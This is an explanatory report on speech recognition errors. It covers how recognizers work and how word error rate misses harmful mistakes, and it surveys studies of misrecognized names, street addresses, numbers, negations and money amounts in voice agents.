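# Speech recognition errors in model knowledge and agent decisions

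## How does speech become text, and how are the errors counted?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into text by computer. The system that does this is called a recognizer, and its output is a transcript. People use recognizers to caption videos, dictate letters and notes, and give commands to phones and voice assistants. Often the transcript goes to another program before any person reads it, such as a search index, a language model in training, or an agent (software that takes actions such as booking a flight or updating a record). A wrong word can then lead to a wrong entry or a wrong action. Wrong words are also hard to spot, because modern recognizers tend to make mistakes that read like ordinary prose.

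Word error rate, the standard measure in the field, shows how often a recognizer errs but not how much harm an error does.

### From sound to words

Most accurate recognizers have an encoder and a decoder. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the steps. The software first cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and measures the energy of each slice in each frequency band. In Whisper, a recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, a slice lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of audio gives 3,000 slices. Two small network layers halve that number. The encoder, a much larger neural network, then turns the slices into vectors (lists of numbers) that represent each moment of sound in the context of the sounds around it.

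The decoder writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the encoded sound and on the text so far. With X for the sound and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens, the probability of a whole transcript is the product of the steps:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X)

The version of this formula in *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) also conditions on a sequence of prompt tokens. These specify the language and task for Whisper and can include user-supplied vocabulary.

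The simplest decoder takes the most likely token at every step. Others extend several candidate sentences in parallel and choose among them at the end. The candidates that remain, with their scores, form the n-best list. Many recognizers also output a confidence score, their own estimate of how likely a word or transcript is to be right. An agent might use this score to decide when to ask the speaker to repeat something.

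In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced Whisper, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model", which helps explain many of its errors. A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Clear audio determines which word the decoder chooses, but when the audio is unclear, the decoder relies on what people usually say.

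Suppose a nurse says "Lamictal", a brand of epilepsy drug, over a poor phone line, and the closest-sounding alternative is "Lamisil", a brand of antifungal. To use invented numbers, the sound alone favors "Lamictal" by three to one, but "Lamisil" appeared twenty times as often in the training transcripts. Together, these make "Lamisil" almost seven times as likely. A real decoder combines both influences inside one network, so nobody can read them off separately, but it is still biased toward the more common word. The output is a real word, correctly spelled, in a grammatical sentence, so a reader without the recording has little reason to doubt it.

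In one extreme case, early versions of OpenAI's Whisper models added speakers' names to their transcripts, and the names were plausible but almost always wrong. This happened because many training transcripts included the speaker's name, which can rarely be determined from the 30 seconds of audio that Whisper processes at a time. OpenAI removed the behavior by briefly training the models further on transcripts without speaker names.

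Recognizers can also invent words when a recording breaks off mid-sentence. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut clips short by hand and gave them to seven recognizers, some of which filled in the rest of the sentence. On the paper's measure of invented content, the seven scored between 6% and 12% in English, and one reached 57% in Korean. The paper's example of the danger is an agent that has to tell "delete" from "delete all".

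Some recognizers use an older, faster design called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which picks a letter for each slice of sound independently of the other letters and so learns no language model of its own. Jurafsky and Martin call it essential to add a separate one, which presumably brings back some of the pull toward common words. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 recognizers in a ranking updated in March 2026. Six of the ten most accurate on short English clips use a full large language model as the decoder, while the best CTC system ranks 34th. The leaderboard's averages can't show whether a stronger language model makes a recognizer more likely to replace a rare name with a common one.

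### Cascades and audio-native models

In a cascaded voice agent, a recognizer transcribes the speech and a language model receives only the transcript. This loses tone of voice and hesitation, as well as the recognizer's second-best guess unless the system also passes on the n-best list, which contains the recognizer's top candidate transcripts. An audio-native model takes the sound directly as input, without a separate transcript.

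Audio-native models, which accept audio directly, can also be used as plain recognizers. Tay and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemini models this way by asking for a transcript. They also argue for keeping an explicit transcript even when a model could do without one, because people can inspect, search and audit it, and because a failure inside an audio-native model may be harder to detect. They tested only transcription, so they have no measurements to support this argument.

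### Word error rate

To score a recognizer, an evaluator needs a reference transcript, the correct version that a person has checked. A program lines up the two texts and finds the smallest number of word changes that turns one into the other. Word error rate (WER) is that number divided by the length of the reference:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the reference transcript of a line from a telephone conversation has 13 words. The recognizer made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the word error rate (WER) is 10/13, or 76.9%. Because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100% if the recognizer adds enough words that weren't spoken. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, evaluators usually count characters instead of words.

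Now take the instruction "do not give more than fifteen milligrams of Lamictal", which has nine words.

| Transcript | What changed | WER |
|---|---|---|
| do not give more than fifteen milligrams Lamictal | "of" dropped | 1/9 = 11% |
| do not give more than fifty milligrams of Lamictal | "fifteen" became "fifty" | 1/9 = 11% |
| do give more than fifteen milligrams of Lamictal | "not" dropped | 1/9 = 11% |
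| do not give more than fifteen milligrams of Lamisil | wrong drug | 1/9 = 11% |
| do not give more than 15 mg of Lamictal | nothing but the spelling | 2/9 = 22% |

Dropping "of" is harmless, but it counts the same as an error that more than triples the dose. The transcript with the worst score has every spoken word right and only writes two of them differently. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would generally like a measure that gives "Tuesday" more weight than "of", but have found it difficult to agree on one that suits every use.

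### Digits or words

To reduce the problem in the table's last row, evaluators normalize both texts before comparing them. Typical rules remove capitals and punctuation, delete "um" and "uh", and turn number words into digits. Radford and colleagues found that normalization lowered WER by up to 50 percent on several datasets, and many other evaluators have since adopted their code. The full set of rules covers only English. For other languages, the code does the basic cleaning and leaves numbers unchanged. *Preference-ASR* (Koluguri, Meister and colleagues, 2026) points out that popular test sets also follow inconsistent conventions for numbers, hesitations, entities and capital letters.

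Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, measured how the format of numbers affects scores. They took parliamentary speech that has two correct transcripts, one with digits and one with the numbers written out, and scored the transcripts against each other. No recognizer was involved, so the ideal WER is zero. The actual WER was 0.98% for English speeches in the European Parliament, 1.27% for Polish speeches there, and 2.17% for a collection of speeches from Poland's own parliament. Converting the numbers in both transcripts to digits reduced these to about 0.3%, 0.3% and zero. Converting only the written-out transcript helped less. Converting only the transcript with digits, which still contained some number words, raised the WER, to as much as 2.89% on the last collection.

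The effect can reverse a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś tested Whisper without a prompt, when it mostly writes digits, and with a prompt that leads it to write numbers out. Against English references with written-out numbers, the prompted version had a slightly lower error rate, 8.38% compared with 8.46%. With numbers normalized on both sides, plain Whisper did better, at 7.87% compared with 8.36%. They estimate the distortion at up to one percentage point on the European recordings and two on the Polish ones. By comparison, the two best open models in the leaderboard's ranking for languages other than English are 0.13 points apart, at 3.70% and 3.83%.

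Normalizers also introduce errors. Whisper's normalizer turns "It's twelve twenty-five" and "It's 12:25" into different strings, so a correct transcript gets a WER of 66%. It merges the spoken list "one hundred, two, one, one" into the single number 10211, which gives a correct transcript a WER of 400%. It also deletes "mm" as a filler sound, so leaving out the unit for millimeters would not count as an error.

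### Measures that look at meaning

Entity error rate is the share of entities (people, places, organizations, products, drugs) in the reference that the recognizer gets wrong. A related metric, named-entity WER, counts word errors within names only. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports it next to ordinary WER for the same recordings. On sentences that people read aloud from Wikipedia, the largest Whisper model in the comparison had an overall WER of 4.65% and a named-entity WER of 30%. A recognizer can therefore have a low overall WER and still get many names wrong. Entity metrics, however, leave out errors outside names, such as a missing "not".

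Semantic distance measures how far apart two transcripts are after a language model turns each into a vector. Dropping "of" is usually harmless and should barely move the vector, but a dangerous change may barely move it either. Lu and colleagues give the example of "depart at fifteen" becoming "depart at fifty", which changes the departure time but little of the wording. For answer error rate, a language model answers the same questions from the reference and from the transcript, and the measure counts the answers that differ. This comes closer to measuring consequences, but it takes four language model calls for each new pair of texts.

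Lu and colleagues built SITAR to grade, in three tiers, how much an error changes the situation that the speech describes. In the lowest tier, only the expression differs, as with a repeated word. In the middle tier, a listener would misunderstand something, but the intended outcome stays the same. In the highest tier, the outcome changes, including what someone decides or does. By these definitions, the lost "of" in the drug instruction belongs in the lowest tier, and "fifty" and the lost "not" belong in the highest.

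To score a transcript, an algorithm finds each difference between it and the reference, and language models grade each difference with the others corrected. The most severe one sets the base score. The others together can add only a small, bounded amount, so no number of stray "ums" can outweigh one reversed instruction. Lu and colleagues scored thousands of transcripts this way, then trained a small model to predict the score without a large language model.

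In one demonstration, deleting "not" from each of four 19-word messages gave a WER of 5.26% every time. On a scale from 0 to 1, SITAR scored the deletion 0.68 where it reversed the reason for choosing a flight and 0.71 where it reversed the choice of flight. In messages about a meeting, it scored a mistake about someone's availability for lunch 0.80 and a mistake about attending the meeting 0.83. The more serious error scores higher in each pair, but the gaps are small, and the error about lunch scores higher than the error about which flight to take. This is a weakness in a measure meant to compare errors across situations.

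The broader test used 30 English passages with planted errors, which two doctoral students graded for severity. SITAR ordered 84% of the comparisons as the grades implied, and 91% where one version had more outcome-changing errors than the other. These figures probably overstate its accuracy. Lu and colleagues disclose that they started with 35 passages and dropped five based on SITAR's predictions, keeping those that best separated the middle tier from the top one. They also did not check the scores against real consequences, such as an agent's failed bookings, or against clinicians' ratings. They note that clinicians often disagree with the standard measures about which errors are risky.

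### Outside the benchmark

The best average error rate on the leaderboard's short English clips is 5.42%, and the best on longer recordings is 7.32%. Jurafsky and Martin's rough figures for English, from around 2023 and 2024, range from 1.4% for clean audiobooks to 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Their figures for Bengali and Swahili are about 50%.

Averages like these don't show which condition caused the errors. Tay and colleagues built the WildASR test set to separate the causes, using real human speech in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. One part degrades the sound, another varies the speaker, and a third contains awkward language, such as very short utterances and sentences that switch between languages. They tested seven recognizers, including Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer versions of some have since appeared. On clean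 read speech, the seven had an average error rate of 5.7%.

Degraded sound raised error rates much more in some cases than in others. Inserting bursts of noise between stretches of speech raised the average English error rate from 4.1% to 6.7% on read sentences, and from 19.9% to 87.6% on conversation. The same noise added 10 points to the error rate in Chinese conversation and about 120 in Japanese and Korean. Error rates were below 3% for English-speaking adults aged 50 and over, but every system had an error rate of at least 18.2% on English-speaking children. Short utterances that people say to voice agents, such as "stop" or "next", had English error rates between 38.7% and 73.9%. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 3.8% on clean read speech but averaged 52.7% on short utterances across the four languages.

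People transcribe these recordings much more accurately than recognizers do. Independent annotators averaged a 4.7% error rate on samples, so most of the speech is intelligible and the difficulty lies with the recognizers. Computer-generated voices, which many test sets use because they are cheap to produce, don't reproduce this difficulty well. When Tay and colleagues had a speech synthesizer read the English-speaking children's sentences in a childlike voice, Whisper Large V3 got 3.7% of the words wrong, compared with 21.7% on the recordings of the children themselves.

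## How often are names and places transcribed wrongly?

Speech recognizers handle very short utterances and rare words badly, and a caller who tells a taxi line "I'm on Arguello" gives them both. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) recorded people saying phrases like this and found that recognizers got 44% of the street names wrong on average. Other measured error rates for names range from about 5% to about 76%, depending on the names, the speakers and the surrounding words.

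### The street-name test

Zhou and colleagues recruited 80 people in the United States through the online study platform Prolific and excluded two whose recordings were too noisy. The other 78 each recorded 29 San Francisco boulevard names in the phrase "I'm on ...", which gave 2,262 recordings. All of them spoke and read English. Nineteen listed English as their only primary language, 49 listed English and at least one other, and ten listed only other languages. The researchers listened to the recordings to check that the speakers pronounced the names recognizably, so mispronunciation probably explains few of the errors.

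The 15 models were five sizes of Whisper, seven models from the speech company Deepgram, two from Google and one from Microsoft. Scoring allowed spellings that sound the same, so "Caesar Chavez" counted as correct for "Cesar Chavez". The 44% is an average over all 15 models, including a Whisper model with only 39 million parameters, so it overstates the error rate of the better ones. Whisper Large, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 27% of the names wrong.

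A second, harder test used 360 street names from 12 American cities and 97 new speakers. All the speakers had a primary language other than English, though most also listed English. The Whisper models averaged about 24% correct on the 3,600 recordings.

*How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a blog post from Together AI, the AI model hosting company where Zhou and colleagues work, gives the average error rate as 39% instead of 44%. It appeared eleven days after the paper and reports on the same speakers, recordings and number of models, but it gives no reason for the change. Accepting more spellings would lower the error rate, but it should also have raised the accuracy for each group of speakers, and both texts give the same group figures: 64% for people with only English as a primary language and 46% for people with only other languages. If every speaker counts equally,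 a 44% error rate implies that about 55% of names were transcribed correctly for people with both English and another primary language. A 39% error rate implies about 63%, almost the same as for the English-only group. The paper describes accuracy as consistently lower for people whose primary language is not only English, so 44% fits the rest of the results better.

Both figures are far above the single-digit WER that recognizers get on standard tests. Zhou and colleagues compare Whisper Large's 27% error rate on street names with an overall WER of 14%. If the 14% comes from the same recordings, part of the gap exists because 58 of the 102 words in the 29 phrases are "I'm" or "on", which are easy to recognize and lower the average.

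### Why names are harder

Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. First, standard tests consist mostly of longer speech, in which the surrounding words help a recognizer guess an unclear one, while "I'm on" offers almost no help. Second, street names are rare in training data, and people pronounce them in many ways. In a sample of about 177,000 American street names, a language model classified a third as having non-English origins.

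Telling Whisper and the Microsoft model in a text prompt that the user was about to give an address helped very little. The models guessed street names more often, but still the wrong ones. Whisper treats a prompt as earlier text in the transcript, not as an instruction, so this result may not carry over to models that follow instructions. A second prompt listed all 29 possible streets, and average accuracy with it was 76%. A real dispatcher's system could rarely narrow the choice that far. Because the models still got about a quarter of the names wrong with the list, how rare the names are can't explain all the errors, and some come from failing to tell similar sounds apart.

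Recognizers transcribe names much more accurately when the names appear in full sentences. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed 106 English dictations by one speaker to eleven commercial and open recognizers in October and November 2026. The messages resembled emails, notes and chat, with names such as "Maria" and "Notion". The recognizers got between 81% and 95% of the words in names right, depending on the system and its settings. On the dictations from a quiet room, no system was clearly worse on names than on other words.

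Familiar names, longer sentences and newer recognizers probably explain some of that difference. Neither study tested the same names, in the same voices, in both short phrases and long sentences, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of context.

*Who Are We Talking About?* (2022), a study of speech translation, found that people and machines both struggle with names from languages they don't know and with names they seldom hear. The two most common machine errors were omitting the name and replacing it with another person's. *The Proper Noun Problem in Speech Recognition*, a Speech Technology opinion article drafted partly with ChatGPT, cites a 2026 conference paper in which recognizers got 88% to 90% of specialist terms wrong on the hardest test sets, compared with 6% to 19% of ordinary words. Those figures are second-hand, but they agree with the other evidence that recognizers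 make more errors on rare words.

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) tested speech recognizers on English with African accents. Most models had a word error rate above 40% on recordings with African names, and also on numbers and spoken financial commands. This rate counts all the words in a recording, so the share of names transcribed wrongly may be higher or lower.

### One program's credits

In *Name-transcription slop* (Language Log, 2025), Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, checked YouTube's automatic captions for the closing credits of one episode of the American radio program *On the Media* against the spellings on the show's website.

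| Name | Automatic caption |
|---|---|
| Molly Rosen | Molly Rosen |
| Katya Rogers | Katya Rogers |
| Candice Wang | Candace Wong |
| Eloise Blondiau | Eloise Blondio |
| Micah Loewinger | Michael Owinger |
| Rebecca Clark-Callendar | Rebecca Clark |
| Jennifer Munson | Jennifer Mnson |
| Brooke Gladstone | Broo Gladstone |

Six of the eight are wrong. Liberman picked the example because it was striking, so it doesn't indicate how often names are transcribed wrongly, but it does show different kinds of error. A recognizer can't reliably choose "Candice" over "Candace" from the sound alone. It needs outside information, such as the program's own description, which one reader of the post suggested supplying. In "Michael Owinger" the sounds are nearly right, but the L has moved from the surname to the first name.

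"Mnson" and "Broo" are stranger errors because they aren't in any dictionary, and no English speaker would say "Mnson." Liberman attributes them to current recognizers writing in tokens, which don't have to combine into a real name. A person reading the captions would notice "Mnson" and could probably correct it. "Candace Wong" is closer to the right name but more harmful, because it looks correct and may well be someone else's name.

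### A small share of the errors

Names can account for few of a recognizer's mistakes even if it often gets them wrong, because most spoken words aren't names. In the dictations that Mansoor and colleagues recorded, 183 of 10,776 words (1.7%) were names. Deepgram's Nova-3 had the largest gap in accuracy between names and other words, getting 81.4% of name words and 91.1% of the rest right. It therefore got about 34 name words and about 940 other words wrong, so names were under 4% of its errors even though it got them wrong about twice as often as other words. For every system, names were 3% to 5% of the words replaced with a different word.

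Even a gap of this size adds only about 0.2 percentage points to Deepgram's WER, so a buyer comparing systems by WER would not see it. The measurement is also fragile, because it uses only 183 name words and the team ran Deepgram without its custom vocabulary option. Deepgram's gap was the only one that stayed statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Names can also disappear without any wrong name taking their place. Mansoor and colleagues sorted errors into four levels by where they show up:

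- Recognition errors are words that a system misheard, missed or added, including names.
- Output formatting errors are correctly heard words in a form the user didn't want, such as "seven" for "7" or Urdu in the Hindi script.
- Language handling errors occur when a person uses two languages and the system drops, translates or respells one of them.
- Errors before the model occur when an app discards audio that it takes for silence.

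Systems with the same word error rate (WER) can fail differently. Zoom's recognizer and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same WER on quiet English, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered speech, the figures were 34.7% and 8.8%, and nearly all of the difference was words that Zoom left out. If a name is among the missing words, the transcript has no misspelling for a reader to question. An app's own software can also cause words to be dropped. Whisper's WER on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4% when it ran behind a detector that removed audio it classified as silence. The whispered clips came from one person, but Zoom and three other systems that dropped many words there also dropped 7% to 31% of the words in whispered recordings of 107 other people.

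### How often the meaning changes

In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) checked transcripts by hand to see how many errors alter what a person said, which a count of wrong names doesn't show. They used five minutes of relaxed conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester.

All 13 speakers spoke regional varieties of British English, and the study had no speakers with a standard accent for comparison. Six came from South Asian families in Leicester and three from South Asian families in Bradford. The recognizer was CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper.

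The 1,341 errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Substitutions were 59% of them, deletions 37% and insertions 4%. The researchers counted a run of misheard words as one error, so "summer's" becoming "some of us" counts once, where WER would count three errors. Pronouns were the most commonly replaced words, at 17.3% of substitutions, followed by nouns at 13.7% and verbs at 13.1%. Proper nouns were 7.4% of substitutions, or about 4% of all errors, close to the share in the dictation study.

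Their own error rate was much higher. The recognizer got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13, a combined error rate of 31% for the names of two cities in the speech of men who lived there. It transcribed "Bradford" as "Baffin", "Brazil" and "profile", among other errors. Because it got each name right only some of the time, one correct transcript is weak evidence that the next will be correct. It got "gurdwara", a Sikh place of worship, right once in three attempts, and transcribed "Gurmukhi", the script of Punjabi, as "good monkey".

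The researchers judged that 88.5% of substitutions lost the original meaning. Some losses were slight, as when "I didn't know that" became "I don't know that". Many are easy to catch, because about half of all substitutions made no sense in context. The troublesome ones are the 26.5% that changed the meaning but made sense and sounded like the original words. For example, one man's remark about Urdu lessons in Bradford became "You can do it in Brazil".

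People who check transcripts miss such errors. Harrington and colleagues made their reference transcripts by correcting the recognizer's output, and found that they had overlooked several errors in the first rounds despite their training in phonetics. In a pilot study by Harrington and another colleague, fewer than half of the participants corrected the wrong place names and pronouns.

### Differences between speakers

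The 18-point gap in the street-name test (64% versus 46%) appeared across all four companies' models. The lower figure comes from only ten people, so its exact value is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues found no significant effect of age or gender.

Error rates also differ between accents. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, they were as low as 12% to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, and above 25% for many systems on West and North African accents. GPT-4o Transcribe's word error rate ranged from 15% to 60% across the seven accent groups, while Microsoft's Azure recognizer stayed between 18% and 26%. An average over all speakers would not show how much the choice of recognizer matters to a particular caller.

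For people who mix languages, the language setting can affect transcription as much as an accent does. Mansoor and colleagues joined English clips to clips in another language and transcribed them with only English selected. Gemini, Deepgram and the team's own copy of Whisper lost the other language in 86% to 99% of the recordings. With both languages selected, they lost it in 33% to 46%. The joined clips came from different speakers, so results may differ when one person naturally switches languages mid-sentence.

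### From a wrong name to a wrong place

The harm from a mistranscribed street name depends on where it leads. Zhou and colleagues sent Whisper Base's transcripts to Google Maps and measured the driving distance between the street the person named and the street the map returned. Google Maps corrected some errors. For example, "Alemony" can still lead to Alemany Boulevard. The researchers excluded 212 transcripts for which Google Maps found no location and six that led to places more than 20 miles away.

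The average distance was 1.26 miles for speakers with only English as a primary language and 2.4 miles for speakers with other primary languages. At San Francisco's taxi fares and traffic speeds, that is about $4 and five minutes for the first group, and $8 and ten minutes for the second. Assuming 2,000 spoken pickup requests each weekday, Zhou and colleagues estimated an annual total of 43,500 hours of delay and $2.1 million.

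They call this a lower bound because it treats every rider as an English-only speaker, but other assumptions raise the estimate. It uses Whisper Base, a small model that gets nearly half the names wrong, and assumes that no driver or dispatcher notices a mistake before the trip. It's also unclear whether the 1.26 miles is an average over all recordings or only the wrong ones. If it covers only the wrong ones, multiplying it by every trip roughly doubles the total. The distances were measured, but the annual cost is a rough projection that isn't based on any taxi company's records.

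### Training on synthetic pronunciations

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on new examples. They needed street names spoken in many accents but wanted to avoid recording hundreds of people. They first tried XTTS, a program that clones a voice from a sample, but when it cloned a German speaker's voice, the English speech had an American accent.

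They then used this tendency to make training data. They had the program speak sentences in another language that contained the street name. In "Estoy en Washington", for example, the name took on Spanish sounds. Software extracted the name, and a person checked each clip. Fewer than 1,000 such clips, from 16 languages, were enough to fine-tune Whisper Base.

On the real recordings, accuracy rose by 60% for bilingual speakers and by 116% for those with only other primary languages. These gains are relative, so a model that goes from 40% to 64% correct has gained 60% but makes only 40% fewer errors. Together AI describes the result as cutting errors by up to 60%, which is a larger claim.

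Matching the accent didn't matter much. Training on clips from one language gave gains of 12% to 18%, with no sign that speakers of that language benefited most. Training on all 16 languages together gave 28%. Results also improved for Vietnamese speakers, although XTTS doesn't support Vietnamese. The gains seem to come from variety in pronunciation.

The gains did not extend to names missing from the training data. Training the model on other street names barely changed its overall accuracy on the San Francisco ones, which ended at 46%. Speakers with the worst original transcripts improved more than others, but some of that pattern would appear by chance, because an unusually low first score tends to be followed by a higher one. A city can download its full list of streets and train on every name, but a company that takes calls from strangers has no such list of their surnames.

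## How often are numbers and negations transcribed wrongly?

Speech recognizers drop or change words like "fifteen" and "not" even though any large collection of transcripts contains them many times, so rarity can't explain these errors as it may for a name like "Arguello". In a set of German survey interviews, nine recognizers missed between 7% and 24% of negation words and between 13% and 38% of number words. In simulated Spanish phone calls, two of three voice agents got about one in eight amounts of money wrong, although their word error rates (WER) were only 5% and 6%. The harm from these errors depends on what a person or program does with the transcript.

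### Changed values, lost digits and formatting

A recognizer can write the wrong number, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", or drop or add a digit in a long string, such as an account number. Both errors change the meaning of what the person said. A recognizer can also write the correct number in an unexpected form, such as "seven" for "7", which leaves the meaning unchanged.

A recognizer can also transcribe a number correctly but get its unit wrong, an error that a check of the numbers alone would miss. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a recognizer on simulated medical consultations with added noise. In one example, pain lasting "two hours" became pain lasting "two days". In another, a patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs was recorded as managing only three or four steps.

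Some digit errors change an amount tenfold. In *SpeakPay*, Subedi (2026) fine-tuned Whisper on 303 spoken Nepali payment commands and tested it on 60 others. The model got 73.9% of the numbers right. Its most common mistake was a missing or extra zero, which turned 5000 into 50000 and 650000 into 65000. Nepali speakers say the size of a number as a word, such as *hajaar* (thousand) or *laakh* (hundred thousand), which the model has to convert into the right number of zeros. The test is small, and some speakers may have recorded both training and test commands, so the model might do worse with new speakers.

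Recognizers often change the format of numbers, and the changes vary by recognizer. The scripts in Mansoor and colleagues' English dictation test contained 276 numbers in digits and 193 in words. Qwen3-ASR spelled out 68% of the numbers in digits, Meta's recognizer 47% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 45%. Two AssemblyAI models instead turned about 41% of the number words into digits. These format changes made up at least 16% of GPT-Live-Transcribe's English errors, although it had recognized those numbers correctly.

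A person can understand "seven" as easily as "7", but a program may not. Subedi also tested a version of Whisper that someone else had trained on general Nepali speech. It scored 0% on numbers because it wrote them out as words and the payment software looked for digits, so the software couldn't use even the numbers that Whisper had recognized correctly.

Formatting can also introduce a wrong value. Huber and Waibel (2024) point out in *Handling Numeric Expressions in Automatic Speech Recognition* that "nineteen forty-five" can be the year 1945, the time 19:45, the price $19.45 or the quantity 1,945, and only the context shows which. They tried several language models that take a finished transcript and then put its numbers in the right form. One model changed a library's opening time from 10 o'clock to 17:00. The recognizer had transcribed the time correctly, so testing the recognizer alone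 would not reveal the error.

### Survey answers in German

*InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026) counts number words and negation cues separately from other words. It uses 27 German survey interviews, held in virtual reality, on subjects such as family, work, income and trust. Each speaker's headset recorded separately, which gave 54 recordings. Five annotators listened to these and corrected transcripts from the recognizer CrisperWhisper to produce a reference transcript of about 57,000 words.

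The researchers then tested nine open-weight recognizers, which anyone can download and run. Before scoring, they put the numbers in the reference and the transcript into the same format, so format should not affect the scores. The table gives recall, the share of number words or negation cues in the reference that also appear in the transcript. For two recognizers that the researchers ran in several ways, it shows the setup with the lowest WER.

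| Recognizer | WER | Number words found | Negation cues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhisperX (runs Whisper large-v3 on speech segments) | 8.0% | 86.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 10.4% | 84.5% | 90.8% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 10.8% | 77.6% | 90.4% |
| Parakeet-TDT 0.6B v3 | 11.1% | 72.7% | 90.4% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 11.2% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Canary 1B v2 | 11.5% | 82.1% | 87.0% |
| CrisperWhisper 2 | 12.8% | 75.5% | 88.8% |
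| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 12.8% | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 on full recordings | 44.5% | 61.9% | 76.1% |

WER is a poor guide to how often a model misses number words. Parakeet has a lower WER than Whisper large-v3-turbo but misses twice as many number words, 27.3% compared with 13.6%.

WhisperX dropped or changed 6.6% of all spoken words and Parakeet 8.8% (WER without added words). Both did much worse on number words, which WhisperX missed twice as often as the average word and Parakeet three times as often. The recall figures don't separate numbers that were dropped from numbers that were changed to other numbers. This matters because a researcher can notice a missing answer and check the recording, but has no reason to question a "four" that should be a "five".

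Many of the missed words were complete answers. Interviewees often replied with a single word, usually "yes", "no" or a point on a rating scale, and every recognizer missed between 13% and 23% of these one-word lines, though CrisperWhisper 2 missed up to 30% in one setup. The recognizers that received only segments of speech missed at most 1% of lines with ten or more words. This fits the high error rates that Tay and colleagues found for one-word commands such as "stop". A one-word answer has no neighboring words to help the decoder, and software can easily discard it as noise between two silences. The human annotators also left out speech in 55 segments, most of which contained either short answers, such as "yes, four", or remarks about the technical setup.

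Whisper large-v3 appears in the table twice with very different results, because the software around a model can matter more than the model. Each recording contains long silences while the other person talks. By default, Whisper uses its earlier output as context for the next stretch, so a phrase that it has begun to repeat can continue across a silence. On full recordings, it found 61.9% of the number words. When WhisperX first cut the recordings into segments that contain speech, the same model found 86.8%.

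The corpus is small and covers one language, one questionnaire and a highly educated group of interviewees. The reference transcripts probably still contain errors, because they began as one recognizer's output and two of the five annotators corrected noticeably less than the others. For the same reason, the table leaves out the original CrisperWhisper, whose WER of 7.4% is misleadingly low.

### Amounts of money

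Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, scored sums of money separately from other words. They work for Freight Technologies, which develops software for negotiating freight rates, and built three voice agents to negotiate with trucking companies in Mexican Spanish. A program played the trucker's side from 47 recordings of one man's or woman's voice. Each agent took part in 77 calls that passed the researchers' checks.

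Two of the agents, built with the software frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, were cascades that used the same recognizer, Deepgram's Nova-3. The third was GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that processes audio directly and produces a transcript separately. The scoring treated "dieciocho mil" and "18,000" as the same amount.

| Agent | WER | Error rate on amounts | 95% interval | Errors / amounts spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
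| Pipecat | 6.03% | 13.01% | 8.3% to 17.7% | 16 / 123 |
| LiveKit | 4.93% | 12.61% | 7.6% to 17.5% | 14 / 111 |
| GPT-Live | 1.47% | 2.86% | 0.0% to 6.6% | 4 / 140 |

For every agent, the error rate on amounts is roughly two to two and a half times the WER. The length of the amounts could explain most of this gap, because an amount usually has several words and one wrong word makes the whole amount wrong. If errors fell on words at random, Pipecat's WER would make a two-word amount wrong about 12% of the time and a three-word amount about 17%, and GPT-Live's WER would give about 3% and 4%. The measured rates are close to these, so they don't show that amounts are harder to recognize than other words. Length can't explain the gap in the German interviews, where Schrottenbacher and colleagues counted number words one at a time.

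The cascades' errors were concentrated in calls with long amounts, self-corrections and repeated high prices. In one line the trucker says "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". The "five hundred" (*quinientos*) appeared in 2 of 13 transcripts from Pipecat and 4 of 13 from LiveKit, compared with all 13 from GPT-Live. The recording was the same every time, so one recognizer can get the same sentence right in one call and wrong in the next. When the "five hundred" was missing, the transcript still contained a believable price, and the cascaded agents mostly went on to negotiate from it. In another Pipecat call, the recognizer dropped the eighteen thousand the trucker wanted and left only "Diecisiete, no" ("seventeen, no"), which was the price the trucker had rejected.

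Popoca Moran and colleagues consider their recognition results optimistic because the speaker used a headset microphone and the audio, though in telephone format, never passed through a telephone network. They ran GPT-Live 18 days after the other two systems, so changes at the providers could account for part of the difference.

### Long identifiers

Reference and account numbers are longer than most prices, so a recognizer has more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each digit right 99% of the time, it will get a ten-digit number entirely right about 90% of the time and a sixteen-digit number about 85% of the time. The surrounding digits don't help recover a missing one, because any sequence is as plausible as another.

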